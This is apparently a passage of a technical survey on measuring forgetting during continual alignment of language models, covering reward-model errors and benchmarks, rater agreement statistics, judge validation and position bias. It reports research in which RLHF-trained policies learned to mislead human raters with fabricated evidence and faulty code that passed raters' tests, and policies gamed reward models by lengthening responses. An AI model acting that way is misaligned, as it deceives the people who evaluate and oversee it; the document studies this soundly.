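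### False retention and false forgetting

Suppose developers train a policy to answer questions and then to write summaries, and during the second stage they replay some of the old questions and reward the answers with the original reward model. Training then continues to optimize the policy against that model. If the policy's answers move from the second row of the table above to the last, the reward model will show backward transfer of +1.14, while the gold model will show a loss of 0.27. The table describes best-of-n sampling, but reinforcement learning produces a similarly shaped curve. False gains can also appear without replay if the reward model for summaries shares a bias with the evaluator, such as scoring longer text higher.

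The error can also make an improvement look like forgetting. Suppose the first stage optimized too far and ended at the last row of the table. Training on summaries might then undo some of the habits the policy learned from the reward model's mistakes and return its answers to the second row. The reward model's score would fall by 1.14, even though the gold score had risen by 0.27. By the error identity, the evaluator's error would have shrunk from 2.32 to 0.91.

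A separate reference reward model reduces both risks. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that aligning a policy to one reward model did not improve the policy's score on another trained on the same data. A second model can therefore expose errors caused by randomness in one training run. It can't expose errors that both models learned from the same comparisons, which is a limitation of CPPO's reference model.

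Errors can also come from the pretrained model a reward model is built on. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from various starting models on the same sets of preference data. On mathematics, those built on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct did better than ones ten times larger built on Llama, whichever preference data they used. If strengths carry over, weaknesses probably do too, so two reward models built on the same model family may well miss the same faults.

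Even models from different developers can share errors. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tested an open reward model before and after it was trained on the HH-RLHF comparisons, and had GPT-4 Turbo label the same pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both times, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both times. Some of the human labels in the second group may have been mistakes or close calls, in which case the two models could have been right. But if those labels reflected what people preferred, a reward model and a GPT-4 judge could agree about forgetting and both be wrong.

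### Tests on fixed responses

Benchmarks for reward models usually measure accuracy, the share of test items on which the model gives its highest score to the correct or preferred response. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a public leaderboard with pairs of responses on chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor, from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts. On most of them, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% for pairs. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users, which lowers the risk that they were in the models' training data.

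The table gives some results from the 2025 paper, including the highest score.

| Evaluator | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

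With only 8 billion parameters, the best reward model scored higher than much larger judges. It got about 3% of the safety items wrong, but a third of those on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without the letter u. If a policy lost some of both abilities, this reward model would be much more likely to detect the loss in safety.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that combines 16,038 human votes on pairs of responses from 20 language models with questions that have checkable answers. On pairs of one correct and one faulty program, the reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward chose the correct program only 44% of the time, worse than guessing. On mathematics it was right 73% of the time. A single average would not show this difference, which matters if a task sequence includes programming.

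### Does accuracy predict better policies?

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is a good guide to how well it performs in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt, all generated by one policy, on tasks including mathematics, programming and general instructions. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

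The link was much weaker when the researchers trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different model from the policy, even when both descended from the same Llama model. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the results leave out any later decline from over-optimization.

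Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the preferences of each. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and some models without this training. The best policy scored 1,216, and the original model scored 1,178. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original, within the margin of error.

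Accuracy on the human votes correlated at 0.77 with these results. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. Scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the results. These figures are very uncertain because they come from only nine reward models. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the true uncertainty is greater because the researchers compared many possible predictors.

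The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also states that reward-model benchmarks do not accurately predict how well the trained policy performs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found such benchmarks useful but not always predictive. In one failure it reports, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while response length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy is too coarse a measure of a reward model because it treats every error as harmful, although errors differ in their effect on training.

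These studies test whether a reward model is a good guide for training. Measuring forgetting instead requires it to rank checkpoints correctly, and the data from Frick and colleagues are encouraging on this point. The reward model Athene-RM-70B agreed with only 67% of individual human votes, but its ranking of the 20 language models had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. Many of its errors evidently cancelled out in the averages.

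However, those 20 models came from many developers and varied widely in quality. Two successive checkpoints of one policy may differ much less, and the later one may have learned to exploit errors in its training signal that the evaluator shares. A more relevant test would have people compare responses from successive checkpoints, then measure how often a reward model detects the same change.

### Scores on different scales

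Averaging raw scores from different reward models gives the most weight to the one with the widest scale. Suppose one reward model scores answers with a standard deviation of 3 and another scores summaries with a standard deviation of 0.5. After further training of the language model, the answers' scores fall by 0.6 points and the summaries' scores rise by 0.25. The average change is −0.175, which looks like forgetting. In standard deviations, the answers' scores fell by 0.2 and the summaries' scores rose by 0.5, for an average change of +0.15.

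The usual solution is to standardize the scores by subtracting a mean from each one and dividing by a standard deviation. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. To measure forgetting, researchers should calculate the mean and standard deviation once, on a fixed set of responses, and use them for every checkpoint. If they standardize each checkpoint by its own scores, every checkpoint averages zero and the averages cannot show forgetting.

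Standardization removes differences in zero point and unit size, but not errors in judgement. A gain of one standard deviation in answer quality also may not matter as much to users as the same gain in summary quality. Two reward models can have the same average standardized score and still disagree about the best responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that such differences among high-scoring responses affect training more, so it compares the full distributions of standardized scores.

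The scale can also change when developers update a reward model between stages, because scores from the old and new models don't measure the same thing. Developers still have good reason to update it, since fresh comparisons can correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit. Suppose the policy covers a distance d in k equal steps, each with a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula from Gao and colleagues predicts an extra gain of βd log k in the gold score.

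Revel and colleagues studied reward models whose scores ranged from −6.9 to 7.1 before training on HH-RLHF and from −8.5 to 6.2 afterwards. Agreement with the human choices rose from 57% to 74%, but 8% of the pairs of responses went from the right order to the wrong one. Standardizing the scores can't undo these reversals, because it never changes the order of two responses.

The update also changed how the reward model scored harmlessness. With other features held constant, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text before the update and 2.09 points higher after it. If a policy's share of harmless responses fell from 90% to 80% and nothing else changed, its average score would rise by about 0.09 under the old reward model and fall by about 0.21 under the new one. If researchers scored the earlier checkpoint with the old reward model and the later checkpoint with the new one,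 the difference in scores would reflect changes in both the policy and the reward model.

The simplest precaution is to save each checkpoint's responses so that researchers can rescore them all when a better reward model becomes available. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes a way to find out what has changed between two reward models. Both models score about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, and researchers standardize the scores. For each prompt, they then check whether the responses whose scores rose most under the new model are longer or have more of some other feature. The paper recommends repeating the check at later checkpoints, because the pattern can change as the policy does.

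### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so that errors peculiar to one of them count for less. How much this helps depends on how far the errors are correlated. If each of m models has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 32%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 40%. When researchers measure forgetting, the correlation that matters is between the changes in the models' errors from one checkpoint to the next. If all the models overrate longer answers equally, averaging them won't remove any of that error.

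Experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models work better when their members are more diverse. They compared ensembles whose members started from separately pretrained models with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Both kinds did better than single reward models, and the separately pretrained ensembles generalized better than the others. But policies still learned to exploit some errors that all the members shared.

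*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles with a gold model in place of people. Its methods include taking the lowest score in the ensemble and subtracting a penalty when the members disagree, according to a review in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that such cautious rules can substantially reduce over-optimization, especially when the preference labels are noisy. Ensembles take a lot of compute to train and run, so some researchers share most of the network among the members or average the members' weights into a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several of these lighter versions. Members that share more of the network are more likely to make the same mistakes.

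Taking the lowest score from several reward models is a cautious rule that works well in training, but it can distort a measure of forgetting. Suppose three reward models all score a policy's old answers at 0.8, and after further training they score its new answers at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The average hasn't changed, but the lowest score has fallen by 0.1, so the rule would record forgetting even if the models disagreed only because the new style was less familiar. It is better to report the average and the disagreement separately. Growing disagreement would suggest that people should check the responses, but close agreement doesn't guarantee correct scores, because the models may share an error.

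## Human raters, and how far judges agree with them

Researchers usually check reward models and language-model judges against human raters, because alignment aims to produce responses that people prefer. However, raters disagree with one another and overlook some errors, so a judge may agree with them only because it missed the same errors.

### How people rate responses

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie. On a Likert scale, the rater grades each response separately, for example from 1 to 5, as CPPO's raters did. Pairwise comparisons reveal small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. Grades put any number of systems on one scale, but one rater may give a 4 where another would give a 3. To measure forgetting, raters can grade both checkpoints' answers or compare the two answers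 to each prompt.

How researchers count ties can change the result. Suppose that, for each of 100 prompts, raters compare a policy's answers from before and after a stage of training. They prefer the earlier answer 30 times and the later one 20 times, and they call the other 50 ties. The later checkpoint's win rate is 20% if only outright wins count, 40% if the researchers discard ties, and 45% if each tie counts as half a win. Some studies report a win-tie rate, which here would be 70% even though raters preferred the earlier answer more often than the later one.

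Studies also differ in whom they use as raters. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they treated as experts, to compare answers to the MT-Bench questions. They also used votes from the public on Chatbot Arena. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) recruited 19 undergraduates, who had to pass tests of mathematics and English reading, to rate solutions to competition-level mathematics problems.

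Raters should not know which system wrote a response. Users' evaluations of language models "reflect expectations more than performance", according to the subtitle of *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026). A rater who knows that an answer comes from the later checkpoint may look for damage. Raters should not see the judge's verdict either. When labelers in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's reasoning. The labelers found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. COPR's human assessment may have had the same problem.

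### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high even when the raters hardly agree about what they are looking for. In this made-up example, two raters check 100 responses for harmful content:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 91 | 4 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 responses, but on only one of the nine that either of them called unsafe. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

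κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two raters agree on 92% of the responses, and each calls 95% of them safe. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each rater had called half the responses unsafe, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

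Kappa can also change when the raters' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two raters each have a 4% chance of mislabeling any response, independently of each other. When 1% of a policy's responses are unsafe, their kappa is about 0.18. If the policy forgets its safety training and 20% of its responses become unsafe, kappa rises to about 0.78. Kappa at one checkpoint is therefore a poor predictor of kappa at another, and it is best to report it with percentage agreement and the share of each label.

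Other statistics suit other kinds of rating. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as a 3 against a 4 on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Tiny Moves* (2026) uses it partly because it extends naturally to more than two raters. The choice of statistic can greatly change the measured agreement. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), pairs of trained raters graded documents from a field experiment. Their agreement was 0.56 by intraclass correlation (which compares the variation between documents with the total variation), 0.46 by alpha and 0.21 by weighted kappa.

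Researchers must also decide how to combine the judgments of raters who disagree. *Tiny Moves* counts an error only when two people flag it independently. This reduces false alarms, but if each person independently catches 80% of the errors, the rule counts only 64% of them. In a forgetting study, such a rule would tend to understate the number of new errors after later training.

### How often people agree about preferences

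In the MT-Bench study, two people who compared the same pair of first-turn answers reached the same verdict 63% of the time. When Zheng and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which both people picked a winner, agreement rose to 81%. Random guessing would give 33% agreement in the first case and 50% in the second. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives roughly 0.4 and 0.6.

These disagreements limit how often any judge can match individual votes. The best possible judge always chooses the response most people prefer. If people divide in the same proportion on every comparison, 81% agreement between two people implies a split of about 89 to 11, because 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.81. This judge would then match a randomly chosen person about 89% of the time. But if people are unanimous on 62% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, two people still agree 81% of the time, and the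 judge also matches a randomly chosen person 81% of the time. The best possible result is therefore between 81% and 89%.

The same limit applies to reward models. CPPO's reference reward model matched the human choice in about 76% of test pairs. If people disagree about Reddit summaries as often as they do about MT-Bench answers, another rater would have made the same choice as the model in many of the pairs counted as errors.

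### What raters miss

Raters may agree with each other and still all be wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then had people rate them and mark their errors. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underrepresented some important ones, including factual mistakes and inconsistency. Raters preferred assertive responses, and assertiveness also distorted how they marked errors. The study offers preliminary evidence that training on preference scores makes a model's responses disproportionately assertive.

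Later training that makes a policy more assertive could hide a loss of accuracy from raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can change raters' errors in this way. They had people rate a policy's output before and after RLHF, on tasks for which the researchers knew the correct answers.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The policy, based on Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right, though reading all of it at an ordinary pace would take about 15 minutes. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

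Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. Raters weren't told which version had produced an output, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct decisions. In the table, "approval" is the share of outputs that raters considered correct. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
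|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading: task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming: two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely increased, so by the error identity, nearly all of the rise in approval was a change in the raters' error.

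The raters had not become careless. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, so the result was not due to a few gullible raters. After RLHF, the policy's arguments for wrong answers, which had often contradicted themselves, were more consistent and included more convincing fabricated evidence, such as statistics. Its programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the raters wrote.

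The programming reward also shows that a reward can agree closely with human raters and still encourage faulty work. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). A program's actual correctness correlated less strongly with the verdicts (0.49). By the usual standard, the two tests would have counted as a good substitute for a human rater, but training on that reward taught the policy to write faulty programs that people approved.

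### A dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the policy in the reading task usually had too little information to answer, because the program cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. Given the full and shortened versions, GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough to determine the answer. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward a convincing argument without being able to check it against the text.

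A policy in this position can do little except guess an answer and write a good argument for it. Even the supplied checkpoint from before RLHF chose the second answer 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take much longer inputs, and let the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little. Its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, though, so the change of model or the added reasoning also mattered. They repeated only this one of the three experiments and did not have people rate the results.

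The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique published on the forum LessWrong. They argued that popular training software commonly truncates inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still face the problem. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source. They also described their trained policy as a "model organism", a model built to study a fault, and still regarded the deception as unintended.

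The criticism seems right about how far the reading experiment applies to ordinary RLHF, because developers would normally make sure that a policy can see the text it has to answer questions about. The programming result is less affected. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, and the policy could write no more than 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

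For measuring forgetting, the raters' mistakes matter more than the reason the policy became misleading. Although the raters had the passage, they approved more wrong answers after the policy was trained. The experiment shows that raters' error rates can change substantially between two versions of a policy. How often this happens in well-run continual alignment is unknown, but a developer who shortens old prompts during replay to save memory could accidentally recreate some of these conditions.

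### GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench

The MT-Bench study did much to establish language-model judges as a substitute for people. Zheng and colleagues generated answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions with six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and collected about 3,000 expert votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties. They also compared the verdicts of three language-model judges with about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena.

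| Comparison | All verdicts | Clear choices only |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first answers: GPT-4 and people | 66% | 85% |
| MT-Bench, first answers: two people | 63% | 81% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-4 and people | 64% | 87% |
| Chatbot Arena: Claude v1 and people | 53% | 84% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-3.5 and people | 54% | 83% |

The "over 80% agreement" between GPT-4 and people given in the abstract, the same level as between two people, excludes ties. Ties were involved in 484 of GPT-4's 1,343 comparisons of first answers, more than a third. By calculation from the percentages, GPT-4 and people agreed on only about a third of those 484. Two people agreed on a little over a quarter of the comparisons in which either had called a tie.

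Leaving out ties also makes weaker judges look better. On the Arena data, GPT-3.5 was only four points behind GPT-4 on clear choices, but ten points behind when ties counted. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself or called a tie more often, and the score for clear choices excludes those comparisons. Studies that report agreement on clear choices should therefore also report how many comparisons remain.

GPT-4's 85% agreement with human raters is higher than the 81% agreement between two people, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better rater than a person. The 85% falls within the 81% to 89% range for a perfect judge, so GPT-4 may often have picked the same answer as the majority. The two agreement figures also cover different sets of votes, so they are only roughly comparable.

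Some of the comparisons were easy because the models ranged from the strongest of the time to LLaMA-13B, a base model without conversational training. On clear choices, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time for models with similar win rates and close to 100% of the time for those furthest apart. Successive checkpoints of one policy are more likely to be similar, so 70% is a better guide than 85% for small amounts of forgetting. There would probably also be many more ties.

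### Validation of newer judges

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the tasks that researchers give to judges have become more specialized. Several papers from 2026 report how well their judges matched people:

- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators check whether 30 responses each broke a rule that the judge had also applied.
- *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts check judges that scored models' work for memorization, validity and structure.
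- *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared three people with a panel of three judges on the political stance of 200 responses.

The table adds the documents from *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, whose raters saw neither the judge's scores nor the experimental condition.

| What they rated | Judge and people | Between people | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rules | 0.71 | 0.76 | Kappa |
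| Scientific laws: memorization | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.88 | Kappa |
| Scientific laws: validity | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 | Kappa |
| Scientific laws: structure | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 | Weighted kappa |
| Political stance | 0.85 | 0.77 | Correlation |
| Documents | −0.40 and −0.21 | 0.21 | Weighted kappa |

In the first five rows, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. On the documents, the judge agreed with each of the two raters less than would be expected by chance, and it was also more generous than people. But the raters also agreed poorly with each other, so their ratings were not a firm standard for assessing the judge.

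The statistics in the table measure different kinds of agreement. The judge gave the same grade as the human consensus only 66.7% of the time for structure, versus 92% for validity, yet kappa was slightly higher for structure. Structure had five levels, and weighted kappa counts a near miss as partial agreement. This weighting is reasonable for describing overall quality, but a judge that often grades one level too high could still hide a one-level decline.

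The result for political stance compares the median of three people with the median of three judges. Medians are less noisy than single ratings, which helps explain why this correlation is higher than the correlation between two people. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* also compares its judge with a consensus of three raters, and treats agreement between individual raters as the practical ceiling for the judge. The true ceiling is higher, because a consensus removes part of the disagreement between individuals. A judge that agrees with the consensus only as well as two raters agree with each other may still have room to improve.

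Judges can also disagree with people even when people agree almost perfectly with each other. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning, in which developers try to make a model forget something, such as the content of a copyrighted book. A judge scored whether the model had revealed the information or tried to look it up. Two people using the same scoring rules gave identical scores to 71 of 72 examples. The three judges tested matched the human scores exactly in only 26%, 64% and 42% of cases. The best of them, Qwen2.5-7B, did better than the larger and newer Qwen3-8B, so size and release date don't reliably show which model is the better judge.

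### Agreement by quality, and on whose responses

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the problem of forgetting because it compares ways of aligning one model. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO and other methods, and used Llama-3.1-70B to judge whether each response was at least as good as a reference answer. Three experts made the same kind of judgement for 1,920 pairs of responses and reference answers. The experts agreed with the model judge 98.4% of the time on safety, 84.8% on proactivity (offering a useful alternative when refusing a request), 77.6% on factual accuracy and 63.2% on conciseness.

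With only two possible labels, guessing would give 50% agreement or more, so the judge's verdicts on conciseness were weak. This matters for the paper's conclusions that DPO's answers were long and that PPO best balanced conciseness and proactivity. Janiak and colleagues advise caution about absolute scores on subjective qualities. In a study of forgetting, the same judge might detect that a model had become less safe but miss that it had become wordier.

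The safety figure, however, may not carry over to the aligned policies. Janiak and colleagues validated the judge on responses from four other systems: Llama-3.1-70B itself, Command R+, Mistral NeMo and Mixtral. If these systems rarely gave harmful answers, the judge could have reached 98.4% largely by labelling everything safe, as in the example with a low kappa. The policies it later scored varied much more. On one set of harmful requests, the harmful compliance rate, as scored by the judge, was 91% for the version without preference training and between 2% and 3% for the DPO version. Human labels for those policies' responses would have been a better check.

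### Single comparisons, rankings and changes

These studies mostly test agreement on individual responses or comparisons, but the forgetting in the score table is a difference between two averages. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a similar problem with its judges, which combine several decisions into one label. The label could be wrong even if most of the decisions were right, so the researchers had four people and two language models check the final labels. A study of forgetting should likewise check the measured change itself.

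A judge can agree with human raters on most comparisons and still mistake a decline for an improvement. Suppose raters prefer the earlier checkpoint's answer on 55% of prompts and the later one's on 45%, with no ties. The judge agrees with them on 60% of the prompts where they prefer the earlier answer and on 82% of those where they prefer the later one. Its overall agreement is 70%, the same as the figure for closely matched models on MT-Bench. But it chooses the earlier answer on only 41% of all prompts, so its results show an improvement even though the raters preferred the earlier checkpoint overall.

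If the judge had instead agreed on 70% of prompts in both groups, it would have chosen the earlier answer 52% of the time. The direction would be right, but the ten-point lead would have shrunk to four points. Overall percentage agreement is the same in both cases, so researchers need to report agreement separately for each group to distinguish them.

Judges usually agree with human raters more on rankings of systems than on single items, as the reward model Athene-RM-70B did. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human ratings of five traits in the models' responses with ratings from a panel of judges. Across 300 single responses, the correlation ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. It was substantially higher when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models.

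A good ranking still doesn't guarantee a correct measure of change. In this made-up example, people and a judge rate four unrelated systems and two checkpoints of one policy out of 10:

| System | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Policy, after task 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Policy, after task 2 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| C | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| D | 9.0 | 8.8 |

The judge's average is always within 0.4 points of the human average, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.94. But human raters record a loss of 0.3 for the policy, while the judge records a gain of 0.2. The correlation mostly reflects the large differences between the other systems, so an error in the one comparison that matters for forgetting hardly affects it.

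A constant error in the judge's scores cancels out when checkpoints are compared, so the relevant test is whether the gap between the judge's average and the human average stays the same from one checkpoint to the next.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* ran this kind of test across model families. Its judge rated work that people had produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 between these gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that does not show the gaps were equal. If the gap grew by 0.18 points between two checkpoints, a 0.15-point drop in human ratings would appear as a 0.03-point gain in the judge's ratings.

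*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* likewise found no significant difference in its judge's leniency between experimental conditions (p = 0.18 and 0.12 for its two tasks). Only 61 documents had a complete pair of human ratings, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

None of the experiments described so far directly tested whether people and judges agree about forgetting. That would require both to rate the same policy's answers right after it learned a task and again after later training. Wen and colleagues had people rate a policy before and after RLHF, but compared the ratings with known answers, not with a language-model judge's ratings. In MT-Bench, people and GPT-4 both judged answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B trained further on conversations. But that training improved the model by turning it into a chat assistant, and the change was much larger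 than most forgetting.

Even a judge that passed such a test would measure the change only as people see it. In the reading experiment with the general reward model, a judge that agreed perfectly with the raters would have shown a 9.4-point improvement in a policy whose accuracy had hardly changed. When a program or an expert without a time limit can check a task's answers, researchers can use those checks to test both the raters and the judge.

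## Controlled tests of bias in language-model judges

A judge may disagree with people because it has a different standard of quality, or because something irrelevant affects its verdict, such as which response it read first. Agreement rates can't separate these causes. In a controlled test, researchers change one feature of a comparison, keep the quality of the responses as constant as possible, and measure how much the verdict changes. They can then predict how the judge's error will change if later training alters the same feature.

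### Position

Response order is the easiest feature to test, because the responses themselves stay the same. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare answers to 80 questions, then repeat every comparison with the answers swapped. The table shows how often Vicuna-13B won in each position and how often the swap changed the verdict.

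| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Wins when first | Wins when second | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second, although both were instructed not to let the order affect their judgement. GPT-4's verdicts were fairly stable when its scores for the two answers differed by at least three points out of ten, but order often determined the result when they differed by one point or less. Position bias is therefore a greater problem when comparing successive checkpoints than when comparing very different models.

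Wang and colleagues tried several remedies on the comparisons between Vicuna and ChatGPT. Three of the researchers labelled all 80 comparisons, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. GPT-4 initially matched it 52.7% of the time. Agreement rose to 56.5% when GPT-4 was asked for an explanation before the scores, to 58.7% when three such judgements were averaged, and to 62.5% when both answer orders were used as well. Six judgements in a single order cost the same and reached 60.9%. The last two results differ by only about one question in 80, so the experiment provides little evidence that swapping the answers helps more than taking extra samples.

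When people also decided the 20% of comparisons on which GPT-4's verdicts varied most, agreement with the correct answers reached 73.8%, above the 71.7% average for a single annotator. But the same people apparently supplied the correct answers, which would guarantee a match on the comparisons they decided.

Zhang and colleagues cite this work as their reason for showing GPT-4 each pair of responses in both orders when they evaluated COPR. In their printed example about Nero, the answer that denies he was evil averages 3.8 out of 5 when it comes second and 4.2 when it comes first. The other answer gets 5.0 in both positions. The reverse prompt as printed also omits "Helpful" from the list of criteria, but this may be a misprint, because GPT-4's printed reply still includes a score for it. The shift remains without the helpfulness scores, with averages of 3.75 and 4.25. A strict test would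 change only the order and repeat each prompt to see how much the scores vary by chance.

Averaging over both orders corrects for a position bonus that is the same for both responses. If coming first adds 0.4 points to any response, each response gets the bonus once, both averages rise by 0.2, and the gap between them is correct. But in the Nero example, the answer that scored 5.0 could not go any higher. The gap is 1.2 points in one order and 0.8 in the other, for an average of 1.0, but we can't tell from the scores whether this is the true difference.

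Averaging results over both answer orders also can't recover a preference that position has overridden. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2.5% of questions in one order and 82.5% in the other. The average, 42.5%, is not far from the 38% average with GPT-4 as the judge, but ChatGPT gave the same verdict in both orders on only 14 of the 80 questions. Its average looks reasonable mainly because opposite verdicts on the other questions cancelled out.

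This cancellation makes forgetting look smaller. Suppose people prefer the earlier checkpoint's answer on 60% of prompts. The judge picks the answer people prefer, except on a random 40% of prompts, where it always picks the first answer. Averaged over both orders, the earlier checkpoint wins 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56% of comparisons, so its lead shrinks from 20 points to 12. It would win 76% if its answer always came first, but only 36% if its answer always came second, which would make the later checkpoint look better.

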